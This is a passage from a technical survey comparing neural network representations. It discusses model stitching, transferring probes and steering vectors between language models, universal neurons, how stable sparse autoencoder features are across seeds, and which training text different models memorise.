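Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, then checked how often each similarity measure rated the correct layer most similar. The correct layer is the layer itself when a network is compared with itself, and the layer in the same position when two networks are compared.

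| Measure | Same convolutional network | Two convolutional networks | Same transformer | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 13% | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as less similar to itself than to a different layer. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations that B would not normally produce. The detectors could often perfectly separate the mapped activations from B's own. This sometimes happened even when both halves came from the same network, cut at the same layer, where the best map would have left the activations unchanged.

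No measure did well across two transformers, the design that language models use. This may be because neighbouring transformer layers are so alike that it is hard to pick a layer's exact counterpart.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together models trained for different tasks on different kinds of data. They could even stitch random noise into an image classifier if the noise formed clusters. Presumably the stitching map only had to send each cluster to a region that the classifier associates with one class. The success of a stitch trained on task loss may therefore mean only that the first model's activations separate the classes.

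### Testing what a network ignores

Networks can also reach the same answer from different cues. One might recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass around it. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a version of stitching that detects such differences by testing what each network ignores.

For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the resulting image, x′, produces almost the same activations as x at the cut in A. B may still respond to the two images quite differently. They train the map on the x′ images, with B's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If both networks are insensitive to the same details, B responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the map learns something useful. Otherwise the targets have little to do with the original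 images, and the stitched model fails.

Four networks were each stitched into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, one with different starting weights, one trained partly without labels, and one trained on images in which a coloured pixel gave away the class. The pixel-trained network did barely better than chance on ordinary images. In ordinary stitching, even this network agreed closely with the classifier when the two were joined at a deep layer. In the new version, its agreement quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. Agreement fell more steeply the more the two networks' training differed, and different starting weights alone lowered it somewhat.

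Direct matching alone did not solve the problem, because it also gave the pixel network high scores at deep layers on ordinary images. But the new test may be too strict. The altered images are built from noise, so two networks could respond differently to them and still use the same cues in real photographs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity to check the test against, and they tested only image classifiers.

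### Moving features between language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues stitched pairs of language models from the same family. The models in each pair differed in size but shared a training corpus and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The maps connected the models' residual streams, the lists of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The researchers fitted one affine map in each direction on ordinary web text and trained the two maps to undo each other. They used direct matching, which avoids the main objection to task-loss matching.

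The standard measure of a language model's errors is its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A rise of d in the loss typically multiplies that probability by e^(−d), which gives the last column below.

| Early layers → late layers | Loss of the second model alone | Loss when stitched | Probability of the correct token, relative to the second model alone |
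|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.81 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance, which seems generous for the Pythia pair and for Gemma 2B to 9B. No stitched model did better than the weaker of its two source models, but all predicted text far better than chance, so a simple map carried over much of the information the late layers required.

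The maps can also move tools between models. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to the larger one through the map was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, transferred less well. After transfer, the share of variation they failed to explain rose from 21% to 42% for the Gemma models and from 17% to 52% for the Pythia models. But on Pythia, training that started from a transferred autoencoder needed 30–50% less computation to reach high accuracy.

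Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to subject matter tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues fitted the map by minimising average error, which may partly explain the difference. Structural features are active more often, so errors in them add more to that average.

### Steering in another language

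Chen and colleagues also tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in other languages. For each of 20 languages, they computed a steering vector from the difference between a model's average activations on text in that language and on English text. For seven of these languages, the table shows what share of 163 responses were in the intended language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
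|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. The two models may represent rare languages differently, but the map may also be less accurate for those languages, since it was fitted on web text that contains very little Latvian. Fitting a new map on multilingual text would help distinguish these explanations.

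The French results are strange because the 2B model's vector worked much better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own vector did. The 9B model's French vector was probably sound, since it worked well in the 2B model. The 9B model's own vectors worked poorly in it for ten languages, which are consecutive in an alphabetical list of language codes, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro). This pattern looks more like a fault in the experiment than a fact about the languages. The poor results also inflate the summary of transfer into the 9B model, which divides each transferred vector's result by the result with the model's own vector and caps the ratio at 1.

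Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, near special formatting tokens that the map was not trained on.

### Using the vocabulary as a bridge

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred steering vectors between language models using a linear map that they fitted without running any text through the models. Language models score possible next tokens using one output vector per token, so the output vectors of two models with the same vocabulary can be paired by token. They used the pairs for 100,000 tokens to fit a map A, by least squares, from the first model's output vectors to the second's. They then took a steering vector v from the first model and added Av to the second model's activations.

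This can work even in earlier layers because the residual stream carries much of an added vector through to the end. If v makes certain words more likely in the first model, Av should make the same words more likely in the second. Consistent with this, reversing the sign of a transferred vector for short-sightedness gave a vector that pointed close to the output vectors of "Wait" and "waiting".

The researchers tested vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in Llama 3 models, and a vector for toxic language in GPT-2. In most cases, transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. The Llama tests measured how likely the model was to choose one of two given answers, which is easier to influence than free writing.

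The method needs a shared vocabulary, so it doesn't apply directly to models from different developers. Even models in the same family may not match well, since the Gemma 2 models' token vectors were much less alike than those within the other families. Lee and colleagues didn't know exactly how the models in each family were trained, and assumed their training data overlapped heavily.

### Reading and steering across developers

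In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared more independent models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness and sentiment, they asked whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering a model towards it.

Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1) in two activations. Within each group, the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100, and the two vary independently. A good probe gives most of its weight to the first activation because the second is much noisier. The standard way to compute the probe's direction is to divide each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.01). A steering vector based on the average difference is (1, 1).

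In all three models, the best probe and the best steering vector were different directions. The best truthfulness probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, but steering with them had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the average difference. In Gemma, the average difference steered the model even though it detected truthfulness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60.

Probes and steering vectors also need different maps. A steering vector is a change in activations, so the map from A to B, M_AB, carries it forward: δ_B = M_AB δ_A. A probe w_A computes the score w_A·h_A. To use it on B, one replaces h_A with its estimate from B's activations, M_BA h_B + b. The score becomes

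w_A · (M_BA h_B + b) = (M_BAᵀ w_A) · h_B + a constant

so the probe for B is M_BAᵀ w_A. If B's activations are the same as A's except that the first is doubled, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). For a pure rotation, as in the earlier example of a rotated model, the two rules give the same answer. Using the steering rule for probes left almost none of their accuracy in all four transfers into Gemma.

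Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text from Wikipedia. Across the 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. For a model whose own probe scores 0.97, that is an AUROC of about 0.88–0.93. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vector. In 11 of the 12 combinations, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

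The gap between probes and steering is less certain than these figures suggest. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, it hides some of the loss in a very good probe. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in 9 cases. The maps were also less accurate on text about the concepts than on neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps. Of the 12 cases, 9 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Still, the results are good evidence that models from different developers share linearly readable information about truthfulness and sentiment.

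### Replacing a whole internal state

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried to transfer the entire state that a question produces, rather than a steering vector, which only nudges a model in one direction. He trained a small nonlinear network to convert one model's middle-layer state into another's, then checked whether the closest match among 20 candidates was the second model's state for the same question. It was 45–50% of the time for three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the match was correct only 5% of the time, the same as chance. Unlike in the other models, the FLAN-T5 layers he used can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

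He then inserted the converted states into the second model while it responded to an almost empty prompt. With states converted from Qwen2 to Phi-3, the generated text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the state for a different question. The text was related to the question but usually did not answer it. For example, a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. For both pairs with Mistral as the second model, none of the 30 trials succeeded.

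The single positive result is weak because it was only just statistically significant, and the 30 trials used ten questions three times each, so they were not fully independent. The evidence that success depends on architecture is also weak. Phi-3 and Mistral have the same general design, and the Mistral failures may instead be due to model size, the choice of layer, or the compression of the weights to four bits. But the study shows that a researcher can recognise a converted state even when it has little effect on the model that receives it.

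### What success and failure can establish

A vector transferred from another model can work even when it differs from the receiving model's own vector for the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred vectors had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own sentiment vector, even though they were no closer to it than vectors computed from shuffled labels were. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction has the intended effect on the receiving model, but not that both models represent the concept by the same direction. The maps in these studies were fitted and tested on limited kinds of text, so a transferred safety probe would need testing on the inputs it is meant to catch.

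The meaning of a failed stitch depends on how researchers fitted the map. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failure under task-loss matching is good evidence of a functional difference, because the map was free to produce any activations that worked. However, training may have stopped at a poor solution. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting training from the direct-matching solution. A failure under direct matching is weaker evidence, because that method treats every mismatch in activations as an error, even one that doesn't affect B's output.

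## Do the same neurons and features appear in different models?

A stitching map mixes all the activations in a layer, so a successful stitch is little evidence that two models contain the same individual parts. The neuron is the smallest part researchers can compare.

### Single neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and others have since retrained. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded the activations of neurons in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. They then correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four.

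With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look good by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, which roughly preserves the layer's information but not its individual neurons. Each neuron's score is its excess correlation:

excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one)

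A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixed ones scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no cutoff is principled.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The versions of each model trained from different seeds share a corpus and a design, so models that differ in more ways would probably have even fewer neurons in common.

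Most universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, to a comma just before the current token, to plurals, or to medical text. Some are easier to understand from their effect on the output, such as neurons that raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens, like the years from 1700 to 2050. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that suppress a set outnumber them at the very end. A few neurons mainly change how certain the model is, with little effect on which tokens it favours.

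Nandan, Chou and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 2025) tracked five GPT-2 small models, each trained from a different random seed, during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, three-quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

When the researchers set the output of the universal neurons to zero, the models' predictions changed a great deal. They report that zeroing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. This is hard to believe because the others make up about 94% of the neurons in these layers, and the comparison group may have been smaller than the description suggests. Removing universal neurons did the most damage in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found most of the single-word neurons in the first two layers,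 so the damage may have come from losing information about which words were in the input.

Two models can represent the same concept as a direction in activation space without having any neurons in common, as in the rotation example. This can happen because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a model can spread one concept over many neurons. The small number of universal neurons therefore does not show that the models represent different things.

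### How sparse autoencoders find features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find such directions. The autoencoder turns a model's activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = the k largest entries of W_enc h + b_enc, with all other entries set to zero

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up a few directions, each multiplied by its strength. The full set of features is called the dictionary. An older design penalises the total strength of the features instead of fixing k. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to describe them.

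Two dictionaries for the same model are easy to compare because their directions lie in the same space. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Many studies count two features as a match if their similarity is above 0.7, which means the angle between them is under about 46 degrees. This threshold is strict in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, though it would be loose in two dimensions.

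Each model has its own axes, so directions from two models cannot be compared directly. Researchers instead run the same text through both models and correlate how strongly their features activate. This is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens.

### Are features arranged alike?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features that respond to the same words are arranged the same way in different models. They compared two sizes of Pythia, three Gemma models and two Llama 3 models, pairing each model only with others from the same developer.

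They paired each feature in one model with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They compared the directions of the remaining features using two measures. SVCCA finds the combinations of dimensions in the two models that correlate best, while RSA, which Koepke and colleagues also used, compares the rankings of distances.

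For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired features at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. Features for related concepts also matched as groups. In the two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Features for countries matched well in Pythia, but between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 the match was not clearly better than chance.

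The gap between the two scores resembles the finding for whole representations, where models were more alike in which items they grouped together than in how far apart they placed them. The high SVCCA scores apply only to features that passed the filters, so they show that the models have some similarly arranged features, but not what share of each model's features these make up.

Lan and colleagues also trained two autoencoders with different seeds on a single model, Pythia-70M. The average SVCCA similarity between the same layers was only 0.376. These autoencoders had seen little data, but differences between dictionaries may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

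### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this variation directly. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They did this once using the columns of W_dec and once using the rows of W_enc, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

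Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. Even with more autoencoders to compare, about 35% of the features in one Pythia autoencoder had no match in any of eight others. Many of the unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature it was paired with responded to a few characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

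This makes simple comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains one large dictionary on each of two models and finds that 30% of the features match. Two dictionaries trained on the same model might match no better, in which case the other 70% would not be evidence that the models differ.

Dictionary size has a large effect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested a dictionary with only 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared three sizes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour.

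| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Features that match across autoencoder seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) | Gemini | 512 | 92% |
| | | 4,096 | 87% |
| | | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
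| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) | Gemma 3 | 8 per activation | 2.7% |
| | Llama | 8 per activation | 2.3% |

The studies use different matching rules, so only figures from the same study are strictly comparable. Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a fixed number of active features (k) agreed less across seeds than the older kind trained with a sparsity penalty.

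### What happens to the unstable features

A feature can fail to reappear because the second autoencoder failed to learn something, or because it represents the same thing with different directions. Suppose the activations for some topic lie in a plane. One autoencoder might represent the plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of its directions. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match.

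In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. An average feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, probably in part because the autoencoders had fewer features and the matching rule compared only the columns of W_dec. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

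The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction's effect on GPT-2's predictions. The researchers tested this by removing features from the reconstruction and putting the result back into the model. Removing unstable features changed the predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for how rarely they are active. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

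The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the dimensions they occupied were much the same in every dictionary. The main directions of one seed's unstable features accounted for another seed's unstable features almost as well as they did for the first seed's. In an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions, the researchers confined 20 of 100 true features to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An arbitrary choice of directions is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not cause every case in a real model.

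As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds as well as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

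### Does more data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more data makes features more reproducible. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features in Gemma 2 2B that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

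| Training tokens | Fixed number of active features | Penalty on total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct activations well from far fewer tokens than it needs to learn reproducible features. Too little data might also explain the very low figures in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. The paper's matching rule is unlikely to explain them, because Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches whether or not they required each feature to have a unique partner.

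The figures from Ghosh and colleagues may be too high for independent autoencoders. In two of their three examples of matched features, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders had the same starting weights, in which case some features may match because of that shared start.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. The older design with a penalty left fewer than 1% of features unstable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

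### Subtracting the autoencoder's own variation

To measure how much models themselves differ, researchers need to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing only the autoencoder. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this for Pythia-160M. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer. For each Pythia feature, they then found the feature in another autoencoder whose strength correlated best with it over a million tokens. One comparison was with Mamba, a language model of similar size with the same tokenizer and training corpus. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running summary of the text.

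| Where they looked for matches | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

When the researchers changed only the autoencoder, the average correlation was 0.19 short of a perfect match. A new model seed lowered it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by 0.02 more. So about three-quarters of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba was there without any change to the model. This estimate is rough because correlations are not additive. Mamba also has twice as many layers, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many possible partners. Even so, the result is good evidence that these small models, trained on the same text, share most of the features that autoencoders can find reliably.

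Simple features matched best, especially those that respond to a single token. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below 0.2 had no clear meaning. The link between complexity and poor matching was weaker when only the autoencoder changed, so some of the mismatch in complex features probably comes from differences between the models.

### One dictionary for several models

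If separate autoencoders choose different directions for the same information, training them together should make more features match. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. All four models share one list of features, and during training the same features are active in every model for each piece of text. Each model has its own weights for reading features from its activations and for rebuilding the activations from those features. Because the models use different tokenizers, the researchers matched up stretches of text.

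The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. Correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as with separate dictionaries matched after training. Much of the mismatch in earlier studies may therefore have come from training the dictionaries separately. Researchers also use joint dictionaries to look for features that only one of two models has.

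Training rewarded the shared dictionary for agreement between models, so the higher correlations are partly a product of the method. A better test is whether the dictionary works for a model it wasn't trained on. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, froze it and fitted only the left-out model's reading and rebuilding weights. The frozen dictionary explained 97–98% as much variation as the left-out model's own dictionary. It did about as well with Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer. The dictionary could not change to suit the new model, but fitting still encouraged that model to use the same features as the others.

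Features seem to be more similar across models in when they are active than in how they affect the output. A description written for a feature in one model usually fitted that feature in the others, though only a minority of features had clear descriptions. Scores for how strongly each feature affects a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

These results cover one late layer of each model and English web text. The main measures average over all tokens, so they depend mostly on common features. A shared dictionary could score well and still represent a rare topic badly. Separately trained autoencoders also reproduce rare features least reliably.

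## Do models learn the same facts and memorise the same text?

Many facts appear only a few times in a training corpus, so two models could share most of their common features and still learn different facts.

Researchers can mostly use a model's outputs to find out which facts and passages it holds, but they have to look inside the model to find where it stores them. The location determines whether a tool that reads or deletes a fact in one model would find that fact in another.

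### How closely seeds agree on the next token

Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If two seeds give the probabilities p and p′ after the same text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) log [ p(s) / p′(s) ]

where the sum covers every token s in the vocabulary. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. The researchers defined convergence as the average of −KL over pairs of seeds and over many texts, so a higher value means closer agreement.

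Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", one seed gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, while the other gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. In the other direction it is about 0.22, so the convergence of this pair is −0.21.

Measured on 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile, the corpus behind all the Pythia models, convergence went through four phases.

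| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing: all tokens are still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models | How to use more distant context |

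The third phase is surprising because the models' errors fall throughout training. Each seed gets closer to the real patterns of text while moving away from the other seeds. This is possible because at step 256 all the seeds make roughly the same crude predictions, based on the overall frequency of each word, and they can partly improve on those predictions in many different ways. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

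The five seeds include seed 3, whose 410-million-parameter run is one of the two runs whose training went wrong. That run is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size, the largest, so models of that size that trained normally may agree more than the published curve shows.

Agreement also depended on the token. Models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, they agreed less after training than before it. This is less serious than it sounds, since untrained models agree closely only because none of them has learned anything. But names, places and technical terms, which carry many of the facts in a text, are mostly infrequent tokens.

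However, the study measured token predictions, not knowledge of facts. Models trained from different seeds can differ in their predictions of the next name in a story without differing on any fact, because the text doesn't determine the name. They can also all rank Canberra as the most likely answer but spread the remaining probability differently.

### Do seeds know the same facts?

No published study seems to have tested several seeds of a language model on the same factual questions and compared which facts each one recalled. The closest evidence comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 between fully trained PolyPythias seeds on two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and SciQ. If each question had four equally popular options, two models would choose the same one 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on about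 62% of questions.

They also compared each model with earlier versions of itself. Between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers at a level of about 0.5, roughly the same as the agreement between two fully trained models with different seeds. These earlier versions were less than a tenth of the way through training.

This may overstate how much their knowledge differs. Models this small get many questions wrong, and two models that both lack a fact may guess differently. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating bad options, which requires less knowledge than recalling the answer. A direct test would have each seed complete sentences such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and sort the results by how often the corpus mentions each fact. The PolyPythias models are public, but they may be too small to know many rare facts.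 Another group trained ten seeds of a model with Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter design, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the snapshots were not publicly available in 2025.

### Testing for memorised text

Memorised passages are easier to compare than facts because there is a simple test for memorisation. A researcher gives the model 32 tokens from its training corpus and has it generate the next 32, always choosing the most probable token. The memorisation score is the share of generated tokens that match the original, and the sequence counts as memorised only if all 32 match, a score of 1.

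Memorisation tests that require more tokens are harder to pass by guessing. If a model guessed each token of an unfamiliar text correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would pass a 32-token test about 3% of the time (0.9³²) and a 50-token test about 0.5% of the time. But with more predictable text, such as a numbered list, it might guess 99% of tokens correctly, and would then pass the 32-token test 72% of the time without having seen the passage. Some text counted as memorised is therefore text that any good model could complete.

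### Small and large models

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) published the first detailed counts of overlap in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested four sizes of GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, and counted a sequence as memorised only if the model reproduced 50 tokens exactly. The 125-million-parameter model had memorised 4,812 sequences, and the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised 4,519 (94%) of them. The larger model had memorised 14,792 sequences, including 10,273 that the smaller model had not.

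| Model | Sequences memorised | Also memorised by the 6B model | As a share of its own | As a share of the 6B model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4,812 | 4,519 | 94% | 31% |
| 1.3B | 10,391 | 9,390 | 90% | 63% |
| 2.7B | 12,148 | 10,722 | 88% | 72% |

So a larger model memorised most of what a smaller one did, and much more. The share in the fourth column is slightly lower for larger versions of the smaller model, perhaps because the extra sequences they memorise are harder, and whether a model memorises them depends more on chance.

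The passages that all four sizes memorised were mostly software licences, code and standard notices about website cookies. One of the few passages that only the smallest model memorised was a conference announcement that broke off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model reproduced the error, but the two largest corrected it to "United Kingdom", so they did not count as having memorised the passage.

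All four models trained on the Pile, so the overlap shows that different models memorise much the same part of a shared corpus. It does not show that they would memorise the same things if they trained on different corpora. The counts probably come from the study's main sample, which deliberately included a lot of text that appears many times in the corpus. A random sample might give a different overlap.

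Two comparisons show that what a model memorises depends on its training corpus. GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, completed only about 6% of the main sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of that 6% was predictable text, such as number sequences and common phrases. The OPT models trained on a corpus that overlaps with the Pile but leaves out duplicates and adds new sources. Even an OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether removing duplicates or the other changes to the data caused this.

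### Five runs on the same data

The GPT-Neo models differ in size, so their overlap does not show how much chance affects what a model memorises. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 training sequences that it could complete exactly when given 25 tokens and asked for the next 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the corpus and trained the model from scratch five times.

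The new models could still complete about 41% of the deleted sequences, often because the corpus contained near-duplicates. The total number of sequences was similar in every run, between 60,035 and 66,077, but which sequences they were varied more.

| | Sequences | Share of run 1's | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by run 1 | 60,742 | 100% | 100% |
| Also completed by run 2 | 49,606 | 82% | 42% |
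| Completed by all five runs | 34,185 | 56% | 3% |

The last column shows the overlap expected if each run completed a random selection of the 151,598 sequences. The actual overlap was much higher, but almost a fifth of the sequences that one run could complete were missing from the next. With each added run, the number of sequences common to all runs fell by less, which suggests that some sequences are memorised consistently and the rest less predictably.

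Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried removing all text that shared any 10 consecutive tokens with a target sequence. Far fewer completions remained, 3,923 in the first run, but all five runs shared 68% of them. The remaining completions include lists of numbered articles and of film posters by decade, which a model can continue by following the pattern. That may be why the runs agreed more.

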